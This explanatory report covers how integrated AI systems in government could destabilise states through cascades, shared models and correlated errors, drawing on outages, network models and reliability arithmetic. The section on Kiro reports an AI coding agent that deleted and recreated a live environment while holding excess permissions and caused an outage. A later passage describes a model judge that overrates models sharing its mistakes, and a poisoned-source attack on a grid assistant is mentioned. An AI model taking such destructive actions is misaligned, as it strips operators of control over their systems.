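# Integrated AI systems and the stability of states

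## What integrated AI systems are and how far governments have adopted them

An integrated AI system is artificial intelligence that runs or steers several public functions linked by shared data, shared models, common suppliers or automatic hand-offs between offices. Governments have used software to assess taxes and pay pensions for decades. In the 2020s, some have begun to connect such functions through AI that can carry out tasks as well as advise on them. They expect quicker and cheaper services. The worry is that heavy reliance on one connected system could cause a state to lose its ability to function, its public's trust or control of itself.

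Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* that the growth of "integrated, all-encompassing systems", in which AI plays an active or leading part, raises the risk of a malicious takeover. For example, terrorists who seized control of a large city's transport system could cause many casualties and a panic, which they expected would make further hostile acts easier.

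The claim covers only deliberate attacks, since it comes first in a list of ways to misuse AI that also includes deepfakes and drones that carry explosives. The article works from scenarios and gives no case of anyone taking over a city's systems. Its technical example is DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM Research of malware that conceals its purpose until it reaches a chosen victim. DeepLocker is evidence that malware can be concealed, but it doesn't show that an attacker could run a transport network after taking it over.

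The debate has since widened to include accidents, dependence and slow political change. These can cause harm without any attacker, and better defences against intruders would do little to prevent them. A faulty update can stop a service as completely as sabotage can. A government may find it too expensive to change suppliers. Over the years, officials may forget how to do the work by hand, and a state that needs less of its citizens' labour may become less attentive to them.

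### Three measures of integration

For most purposes, three measures are enough to describe how integrated an AI system is: how many functions it links, how much those functions share (records, a model, a cloud provider, a login), and how much the AI does before a person gives approval.

That last measure depends on what counts as an AI agent. In this report, an agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a similar definition, which Inria Chile (2026) quotes. Under that definition, an agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools to reach specific goals, and adapts as its inputs change. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), reserves "agentic AI" for a set of coordinated agents that divide up a task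 and pursue complex objectives over long periods. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. Government announcements use "agentic" much more loosely, which makes their figures hard to compare.

An imaginary benefits office starts with a chatbot that explains who qualifies for housing support. The chatbot serves one function, draws on published rules and takes no action. If a wrong answer misleads an applicant, the caseworker who later reads the file can still correct the mistake. Next, the office lets a model read the application files and draft decisions for a caseworker to sign. The model still serves one function, but it now handles personal data and has some influence on who gets paid.

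Then the office replaces the drafting tool with agents. One fetches the applicant's income from the tax authority, another checks identity against the national register, and another approves the claim and instructs the payment system. Staff see only the cases that the agents flag, so no person approves an ordinary claim. The benefits, tax, identity and payment systems now share records and a login, and quite possibly a model. An out-of-date income record at the tax authority, which would not have affected the chatbot, can now stop the benefit somebody uses to pay rent before any caseworker has looked at the file.

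A system can be high on one measure and low on another. An office could connect a dozen databases and leave every decision to a clerk, or it could let an agent with no connections to other systems act on its own. The concern about the state as a whole, rather than individual applicants, is strongest where all three measures are high. Approval is the hardest to judge from outside, because a clerk who has to approve several hundred recommendations a day may do little more than sign them.

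### What counts as destabilisation

In this report, destabilisation means a serious loss of a state's ability to deliver essential functions, of its accepted authority, or of settled control over it. Between states, it means a sharp rise in the risk of conflict. Many failures annoy people without weakening a state, and counting every outage as destabilisation would make the term too broad to be useful.

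That definition relies on two older terms from political science. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that the government has the right to rule. A government can have either without the other. It may pay every pension on time but lose legitimacy because its software wrongly identified thousands of people as fraudsters, or it may be popular but unable to pay anyone. Control is a separate matter, since a small group could seize a state whose services all work perfectly.

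If the agents in the benefits office stop for an afternoon, the result is an inconvenience. But if they stop for six weeks, nobody on the staff remembers how to pay a claim by hand, and several hundred thousand households miss their rent, the state has lost capacity in an essential function. No agreed number of days or households separates the two cases. Telling them apart takes some judgement, based on how long the failure lasts, how many people it affects and whether a fallback exists (another way of delivering the service, manual or technical). A failure counts as a loss of capacity sooner in critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss would endanger public safety, the economy or government, such as power, water, payments and communications.

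### Adoption in late 2026

No single AI system yet runs a state. Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, according to the OECD Working Group, but that could mean a translation tool or an agent with access to the tax rolls.

The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target for its own administration. In April 2026 its Cabinet announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying the AI would be used for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it, which gives officials a reason to overstate adoption.

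The target's wording has since changed. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November uses the phrase "models supported by Agentic AI" for half of operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This can be read as a weaker commitment, because an agent that fetches documents for a clerk supports a procedure without executing it. Neither announcement gives a rule for counting the half, so the government could meet its target with very different amounts of automation.

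The first four federal agents, which the government launched in May, are modest by comparison. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes what each does:

- The procurement agent streamlines sourcing for procurement teams.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for service staff.
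- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to resolve faults.

As described, the four agents mostly assist officials. Nothing in the descriptions suggests that the tax agent passes its findings to the procurement agent, or that any of the four makes a final decision about a citizen.

Services that complete transactions by themselves are easier to find in the emirates. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) distinguishes them from services still in development. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which has 3.8 million users, renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July the emirate of Ajman announced that an AI assistant had renewed a trade licence. If a shop's tenancy contract also needs renewal, the assistant coordinates with the municipal department first, which makes it a small working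 example of linked functions. Dubai's electricity and water authority describes 16 of its 21 services as autonomous. These are customer services, such as activating a supply, responding to technical reports and reconciling payments, and do not include control of the grid. All of this information comes from the state news agency and the authorities that run the services.

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority, a useful comparison with the example from 2019, has developed an agentic assistant. Its first tasks are to renew vehicle registrations, take payment for fines, issue clearance certificates and renew number-plate reservations. An intruder who captured the assistant could do serious harm to people's records and money but could not use it to direct traffic.

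Of the Emirati projects, Mira comes closest to an integrated AI system in the full sense. Ministers unveiled this government assistant on 23 November 2026. It will open to the public in March 2027, and officials say it will offer all government services before the end of that year, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026). Mira will hold users' data and official documents and apply for services on their behalf. The demonstrations in Gulf News' *Meet Mira* covered passports, identity cards, residence and work permits, medical appointments and school records, using a single chat. The Cabinet has instructed every federal entity to connect its services to Mira.

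The UAE government has also approved FedAI, a common platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their AI agents, accessed through a single gateway. A data-sharing policy from April adds the principle that government should collect data once and reuse it across entities. The Emirati design is thus deliberately highly integrated in the number of functions it covers and the data it shares, but less so in its ability to act without approval. Mira, the UAE's AI agent, may ask the user to confirm a step, and some procedures will still need the responsible office to intervene, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). So far, Mira has only been demonstrated and given a timetable.

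China has set larger but broader targets. The State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025 calls for AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Governance is one of six priority fields, but the percentages describe uptake across the economy and society, so they do not show how much of the Chinese state's own work AI performs.

The United States government uses many separate AI tools. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, listed 3,611 AI uses in its inventory for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41 agencies and a rise of 69%. The two agree on the 2025 total, but their growth rates differ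 because Brookings' percentages imply a higher 2024 base of about 2,130 uses.

That total is a poor guide to how much AI is in use. It includes planned uses, pilots and retired systems (about 9% of the list), and it leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* points out. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting rather than a major change in use. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings finds that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage had not moved beyond the pilot stage.

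Two other figures from Brookings matter more for the stability of a state than the headline figure. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies disclosed an origin. But a count of uses doesn't measure how they are linked. Several thousand tools that never exchange a record would be less integrated than the one imaginary benefits office with its agents.

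American agencies have also started to use agents, though the figures on adoption are uncertain. In a survey reported by ExecutiveGov (2026) and sponsored by ServiceNow, which sells such software, 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agentic AI, and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses agents at its virtual contact centre to help collect patient information. The tax service, the IRS, uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process customer requests in three of its offices. A Salesforce executive said these agents will not disburse funds or make final decisions. If that is true, the IRS has given its agents less power than the imaginary benefits office, which let an agent instruct the payment system.

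### What governments hope to gain

Governments have good reasons to adopt integrated AI systems. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists higher productivity, greater resilience and better public services as the aims of digital government. Resilience matters here because the case against integration is largely that it makes a state less resilient. The Emirati government expects lower operating costs and faster service, and wants to reach people in their own languages. In a demonstration described in The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026), Mira guided a worker in Tagalog. Savings to date can be small. The Emirati industry minister credited AI with saving about 14,600 staff hours a year in his department, roughly the working time of eight people.

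In the United States, the agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid processes four to five million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). No realistic amount of hiring would let people read all those claims. The agency runs about 250 models daily to pick out suspicious billing. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an automated decision support system helped to cut the average time for a disability claim from 141 days to 81, and the backlog fell below 100,000 for the first time since 2020.

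That is a gain in state capacity as defined above, and anyone who would have governments leave AI alone has to account for it. However, the department reported that it decided 94% of individual issues correctly but only 83% of claims. These figures do not separate the software's errors from the staff's. The gap between the two rates is roughly what multiplication would produce. If a veteran's claim raises three separate issues, each with a 94% chance of a correct decision, the chance that all three are decided correctly is about 83%.

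## How a failure in one service spreads to others

A wrong decision on a veteran's disability claim usually harms only that veteran. A failure is more dangerous to a state when it starts a cascade, in which other services that depend on the failed one stop working in turn. How far a cascade spreads depends mostly on how closely the services depend on each other and on whether anyone can stop it in time.

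### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. He called it tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no easy place to pause. A post office is loosely coupled because letters can pile up when the sorting machine jams, and staff can sort them later. In a chemical plant, which is tightly coupled, operators cannot pause a reaction while they work out what went wrong.

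Operators can usually cope with a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. Slack gives them time to understand a strange fault, and in a simple system they recognise the fault at once and can have a response ready. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, they face a fault they don't understand and have no time to study it. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they followed from the design and would happen sooner or later, however careful the staff. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He placed industries on his two scales by judgement, so the theory is better at explaining an accident afterwards than at predicting which system will have the next one.

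An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, fits his description closely. It began late on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes it to a timing bug in the conventional automation that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. AWS's explanation does not involve AI.

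A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, and another program, the Enactor, puts them into effect. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so that the failure of one would do no harm. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's address, a faster Enactor had applied an even newer list and begun to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted the old list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty, and staff had to step in because the automation could not repair it.

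Engineers restored the address records after two hours and 37 minutes, but knock-on failures extended the disruption to 14 hours and 32 minutes. The software that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew its "leases" on them, and these leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines selectively.

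That recovery led to another fault. New servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic removal.

Some effects reached well beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used a common type of login could not get into Redshift, another AWS database, because it looked up their user groups through a service in Northern Virginia. Customers also had trouble opening support cases. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the outside network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, put the disruption at over 15 hours and listed Slack and Snapchat among the affected services. But the failure spread through particular dependencies, so servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in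 other regions could still use those copies.

### A model of two dependent networks

Perrow described coupling in words, and physicists have since calculated how much damage two coupled networks can take before both fall apart. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues had in mind power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need electricity from those stations (*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010).

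The model has two networks of equal size. Links within each network are random, and every node (such as a power station or a computer) depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. Even an undamaged node stops if it is cut off from that cluster.

Suppose a storm knocks out some power stations at random. The computers that depend on them stop too. Their loss breaks the computer network into pieces, and computers outside the main piece also stop. The stations that relied on the stopped computers then shut down, which breaks up the power network further. The cycle repeats until nothing new fails.

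The end state satisfies one equation:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes left after the first damage, k is the average number of links per node within its own network, and P is the share still working when the cascade ends. A link leads to a working node with probability P, so the chance that none of a node's links does is exp(−kP), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − exp(−kP). This term is squared because the node needs a connection in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. P appears on both sides because whether any node works depends on how many others do.

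*Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) gives this form of the equation for any number of networks, with the exponent equal to the number of networks. With an exponent of one, the equation describes a network on its own. The table gives the solutions when each node has four links on average (k = 4).

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
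|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

With an average of four links per node (k = 4), the single network shrinks smoothly as nodes are removed and keeps a large connected part until 75% of them are gone. The coupled pair collapses when p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, falls to 2.4554/k. For k = 4 this is 0.614, or a loss of about 39%. Just before that point about 31% of the nodes still work, but slightly more damage reduces that share to zero.

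The suddenness of the collapse is more troubling than the lower threshold. After a loss of 30%, the pair is doing only moderately worse than the single network, and an official who watched the share of working services would have little warning of what another nine percentage points of damage could do. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that the number of rounds in a cascade grows sharply near the threshold, so a collapse can begin with a long run of small losses. The model doesn't include how long each round takes. People would have time to intervene if a round took a week, but probably not if it took a second.

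Each additional network lowers the threshold. For k = 4, the equation gives a collapse at a loss of about 23% for three networks and 12% for four. The imaginary benefits office linked four functions (benefits, tax, identity and payments), but the 12% figure is not a forecast for it, because its systems are not random networks and the number of links is invented.

A single network with hubs, the few nodes with very many links, withstands random damage well because a random failure seldom hits a hub. In the model, coupling two networks reverses this advantage, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. For example, a national login that every agency uses is a hub, but it may run on a server with an ordinary battery and cooling unit.

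### How far the model applies to real services

In the original model, every node depends on the other network and has no fallback. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a share of the nodes depend on the other network. When dependence is weak enough, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the collapse is gradual instead of sudden. If two networks have the same average number of links and all of network B depends on network A, the collapse becomes gradual once the share of A that depends on B falls to about 21%. At that point, with an average of four links per node, B survives until about 54% of A's nodes are gone, compared with 39% under full dependence.

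This matters for the design of public services, because an office that can work from its own records for a while is, in effect, a node that does not depend on the other network. But partial independence does not always prevent an abrupt collapse. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models networks whose nodes link only to their neighbours on a grid, roughly as pipes and power lines do. Any degree of coupling between two such networks made the collapse abrupt. Physical infrastructure may therefore gain less from partial independence than office systems, whose links need not follow geography.

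A larger difficulty is that these models leave out recovery. A failed node stays failed, and no one reroutes traffic, borrows equipment or uses the telephone instead. AWS's engineers, by contrast, repaired and restarted systems, and some of its customers switched to other regions. The sharp threshold is also exact only for infinitely large networks. With a few hundred nodes, the same amount of damage could bring down one system but not another. The models explain how linked services can look healthy and then fail suddenly, but a government cannot use them to work out how close its own services are to that point.

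### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government had gathered much of its computing in one place. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs the state's main data centres. Firefighters took nearly 22 hours to put it out. AI played no part in causing the fire, but an integrated AI system would depend on the same kind of centralisation.

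The fire took 647 systems offline by the government's first count, 436 of them public and 211 internal, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* (2025). Only 96 were on the floor that burned. Officials shut down the other 551, which were undamaged, because the fire had disrupted the air conditioning and humidity control and they feared the servers would overheat, a vice minister explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*.

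So about 85% of the systems went down because they shared a building and its cooling with the ones that burned. The network equation would not have predicted this. With four links per node, a random loss of 15% leaves about 78% of a coupled pair working, but in Daejeon everything stopped. All the systems relied on the same cooling, so the damage did not have to spread from one to another. The cooling was a single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss stops everything that relies on it, and good design in the separate systems would not have made up for it.

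The failure then spread outside government. Banks, which rely on official systems to verify identity, reported trouble opening accounts by mobile phone, issuing digital certificates and registering passwords. The state housing finance corporation warned of delays to mortgages and pensions. This part of the failure is closer to the cascades in the models, because the banks' own computers were working but got no response from the state's.

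Only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had server-level disaster recovery, in which a separate server takes over at once, according to figures from a lawmaker's office reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 destroyed systems had it. The agency also had no backup elsewhere of G-Drive, a shared store for civil servants' working documents, because it was too large and slow. About 191,000 officials at 74 agencies reportedly lost the files they had saved there.

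The government did not know at first how many systems it had lost, because the internal management system that held the full list had also gone down. Officials needed that list to plan the recovery. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports that the government raised the count to 709 on 9 October, once it had restored the management system.

Officials had said a return to normal could take up to two weeks. By the Monday after the fire they had restored 62 systems, including the main public portal (Government24) and the postal service's banking, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*. By 15 October they had restored 309 of the 709 systems overall, but 77.5% of those in the highest-priority grade, according to The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems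 Restored After Fire*. The last three systems returned by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* lists some of the disruption to people and firms, including trouble booking cremations and a halt to the state's online procurement system. Parliament approved about 392 billion won for emergency equipment, better disaster recovery and the gradual relocation of the Daejeon centre.

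The fire probably did not destabilise the state, since control of the country was never in question. The state lost a good deal of capacity for a few weeks, and in some functions for three months, but the services that most people use came back first. Officials kept others going by improvised means, including disease reporting by telephone and online form. Even so, the president had to apologise that the government had no better backup after similar outages in 2023, and a country with less money and fewer engineers might have recovered more slowly. The fire is good evidence that centralisation can turn a local accident into a national one, and that a capable state can absorb such an accident.

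### What AI agents add

Centralised computing can harm a state even if the state uses no AI. AI agents change how errors pass between linked services and how quickly those services act on them.

In the imaginary benefits office, one out-of-date income figure could stop a payment. The agent that approves claims cannot tell that the figure is old unless somebody designed the hand-off to include a date. A clerk might have noticed that the payslip in the file disagreed with the tax record, or phoned the applicant. The agents may pass on the figure without flagging that it could be wrong.

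The wrong decision then goes into a shared record, where other offices take it as fact. A housing agency's agent reads that the applicant's benefit has stopped, concludes that her circumstances have changed, and opens a review. Her file now appears to show two separate signs of a problem, but both come from the same stale figure. The Emirati principle of collecting data once and reusing it everywhere spares people from filling in the same form five times, but it also removes the second copy that might have exposed a mistake in the first.

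Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe the same mechanisms in critical infrastructure in *SoK* (2026). They imagine an electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. A tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other automated tools reuse the same bad information and make the fault harder to contain. Their example begins with an attacker, but an out-of-date manual could start the same sequence. The paper presents a framework based on a review of existing work, so it does not estimate how often this happens.

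This has happened on a small scale at least once. In March 2026 Amazon acknowledged that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that this had played a part in one of several recent incidents on its shopping site. The company maintains that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user's error have a broader effect than they should have. Most cascades can fairly be described that way. Still, an outdated wiki page does little harm while nobody reads it, and an AI tool that turns it into confident advice spreads its errors to more people.

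Errors also accumulate faster. A clerk who misunderstands a rule might get 50 claims wrong in a day, while agents that make the same error might get 20,000 wrong. If the office takes two days to notice, the clerk will have made 100 mistakes and the agents 40,000. These figures are invented, but errors build up in the same way in any system that acts faster than people check it. Thapa and colleagues list decisions at machine speed as one way human control breaks down, because the chance to step in may pass before anyone notices it.

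Speed can also help, because software can detect and undo some faults faster than any person. AWS says its address automation had recovered from a wide variety of problems before the October outage. But the changes the company planned afterwards included restoring some of what Perrow calls slack, by limiting how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

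Agents might also cause trouble when none of them is faulty. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, consider what could emerge when many agents respond to each other. In their scenario of an AI-run electricity market, trading agents show herding behaviour and make the market volatile. They warn that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout. No repair crew could find the broken part in the herding case, since no part would have broken. However, these are exploratory scenarios, and the study presents them as such. (If offices use the same model, they can also make the same error at the same time without any hand-off between them, but that is a shared fault and not a cascade.)

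### The dispute over Kiro

The closest thing to a public test of these worries again involves AWS, and the two sides disagree about what it proves. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS's own AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper it was at least the second recent disruption centred on an AI tool. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

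Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and called the claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. The company told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls that a coincidence, while its critics don't deny that the engineer had too much access. In the most detailed account, the access made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have typed the same command. But an engineer would quite likely have hesitated before deleting a live system to make a change to it,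 and an organisation loses that hesitation when it lets an agent act without approval. The public evidence cannot settle how much weight this deserves, because it comes from unnamed employees who blame the tool and from the company that sells it.

Both sides agree that the outage was small. According to Amazon, it affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Neither account describes any spread to other services. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent with too much access can take a destructive step, but not that such a step will set off a cascade. The October outage, which happened without AI, is a better example of a cascade.

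Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This should catch some mistakes by people and agents but also slow work somewhat, and the slowdown will affect the company more as its staff use Kiro more. Managers had set a target for 80% of staff to use the tool every week.

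## How a shared model makes separate institutions fail together

In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share the same weakness. Unlike a cascade, it doesn't need a connection through which one part's failure can cause the next.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems on the same morning. The hospitals' computers failed because they ran the same program and received the same file as the airlines' computers, not because the airlines' computers brought them down. Institutions that all rely on one AI model are exposed in the same way, although the fault in this case was not in an AI model.

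Cutting the connections between offices can stop a cascade, but it doesn't remove a weakness the offices share. Suppose a benefits office and a housing agency exchange no data but use the same model to read payslips. An employer changes its payslip layout, and the model starts reading the tax column as income. Both offices refuse the same people on the same day. An official who compares the two sets of decisions will see that they agree, and may take this as confirmation that both are right.

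### The arithmetic of a common cause

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model. The chance that all of n units fail is about

P = bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance that any one unit fails in a given period, and b (the beta factor) is the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the units. The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs and makes every unit fail. The second is the chance that all the units fail from separate causes in the same period.

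If three agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year (q = 0.01), and a tenth of those failures have a common cause (b = 0.1), the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The chance that all three fail together is therefore about 1 in 1,000. If the agencies were fully independent, it would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million. These inputs are invented, but they show how a fairly small overlap in causes can make joint failure about a thousand times more likely.

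Adding agencies barely changes the result. With ten instead of three, the second term is almost zero, but the result is still 1 in 1,000 because the common cause disables every agency, however many there are. A government that wants a lower figure has to reduce b or q.

The same problem affects layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a case where several AI safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and an accident happens only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 billion, which implies there are ten techniques. With b = 0.1 in the beta-factor formula, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, the same as for a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

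The chance of joint failure therefore depends heavily on b, which can differ widely between systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scoring method for control systems in nuclear plants that can give values of b from 0.001 to 0.3. For the three agencies, the chance of joint failure would then be between about 1 in 91,000 and 1 in 333.

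Even in engineering, analysts usually know a good deal about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every unit or none. The alpha-factor model, which the paper uses instead, gives separate probabilities to one, two or more units failing at once, but it needs even more data on joint failures.

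For agencies that use the same AI model, b depends on how many of their failures come from the model. If most come from local server problems and staff shortages, b could be small. It rises as the model takes over more of the work.

### Why a second vendor may not help

Buying models from different suppliers lowers b only if the models make different mistakes, and the best evidence so far suggests that they often don't.

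*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models to multiple-choice questions, using two public leaderboards. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

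| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if picked at random | Same wrong answer, observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would also tend to pick those answers, so part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. The reason makes little practical difference to a government that bought two models so that one would catch the other's errors.

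When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2 on the Helm leaderboard. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy also mattered. By the study's estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13 points more often on Helm. On Helm, two such models from rival companies would therefore share more of their mistakes than two average models from the same company.

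The models that an agency would most like to use are also the ones most likely to make the same mistakes. An agency also cannot assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Suppliers can also share parts that their customers never see. Thapa and colleagues use "AI supply chain" for everything needed to build and run a system, from training data and model weights to software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. Two agencies may contract with different companies whose products run on the same cloud service or are adapted from the same model. A rule requiring several suppliers would then add paperwork without making the agencies' systems much more independent.

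Using one model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade other models' answers, and it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself. When the judge and the other model chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. It overrated models from its own company or family the most. An agency that audits its benefits model with a second model would miss the errors that both models make.

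The study is a limited guide to government in 2026. Its questions were multiple choice, and the newest models in its hiring tests date from late 2024. Kim and colleagues point out that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that pattern has continued, current models' mistakes are more alike than those of the models in the study, but this is an extrapolation. The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used for b in the formula, which is the share of failures that have a common cause.

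### When a more accurate algorithm makes decisions worse

The danger described so far comes from a fault in the shared model, but sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm works normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

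In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from a single algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people they hire.

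Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak candidate second. If both firms use it, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the weak one. An independent evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh and might well have noticed someone better.

The theorem assumes that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top-ranked candidate on either list is better on average than the second-ranked candidate on that list. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

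The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers a human evaluator, because a second opinion is worth having. The proof then raises the algorithm's accuracy until the firm is indifferent between the two. At this point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would with a human evaluator against a rival using the algorithm. Each would do better if both used human evaluators, because a rival with a human evaluator is weaker. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than if neither had it.

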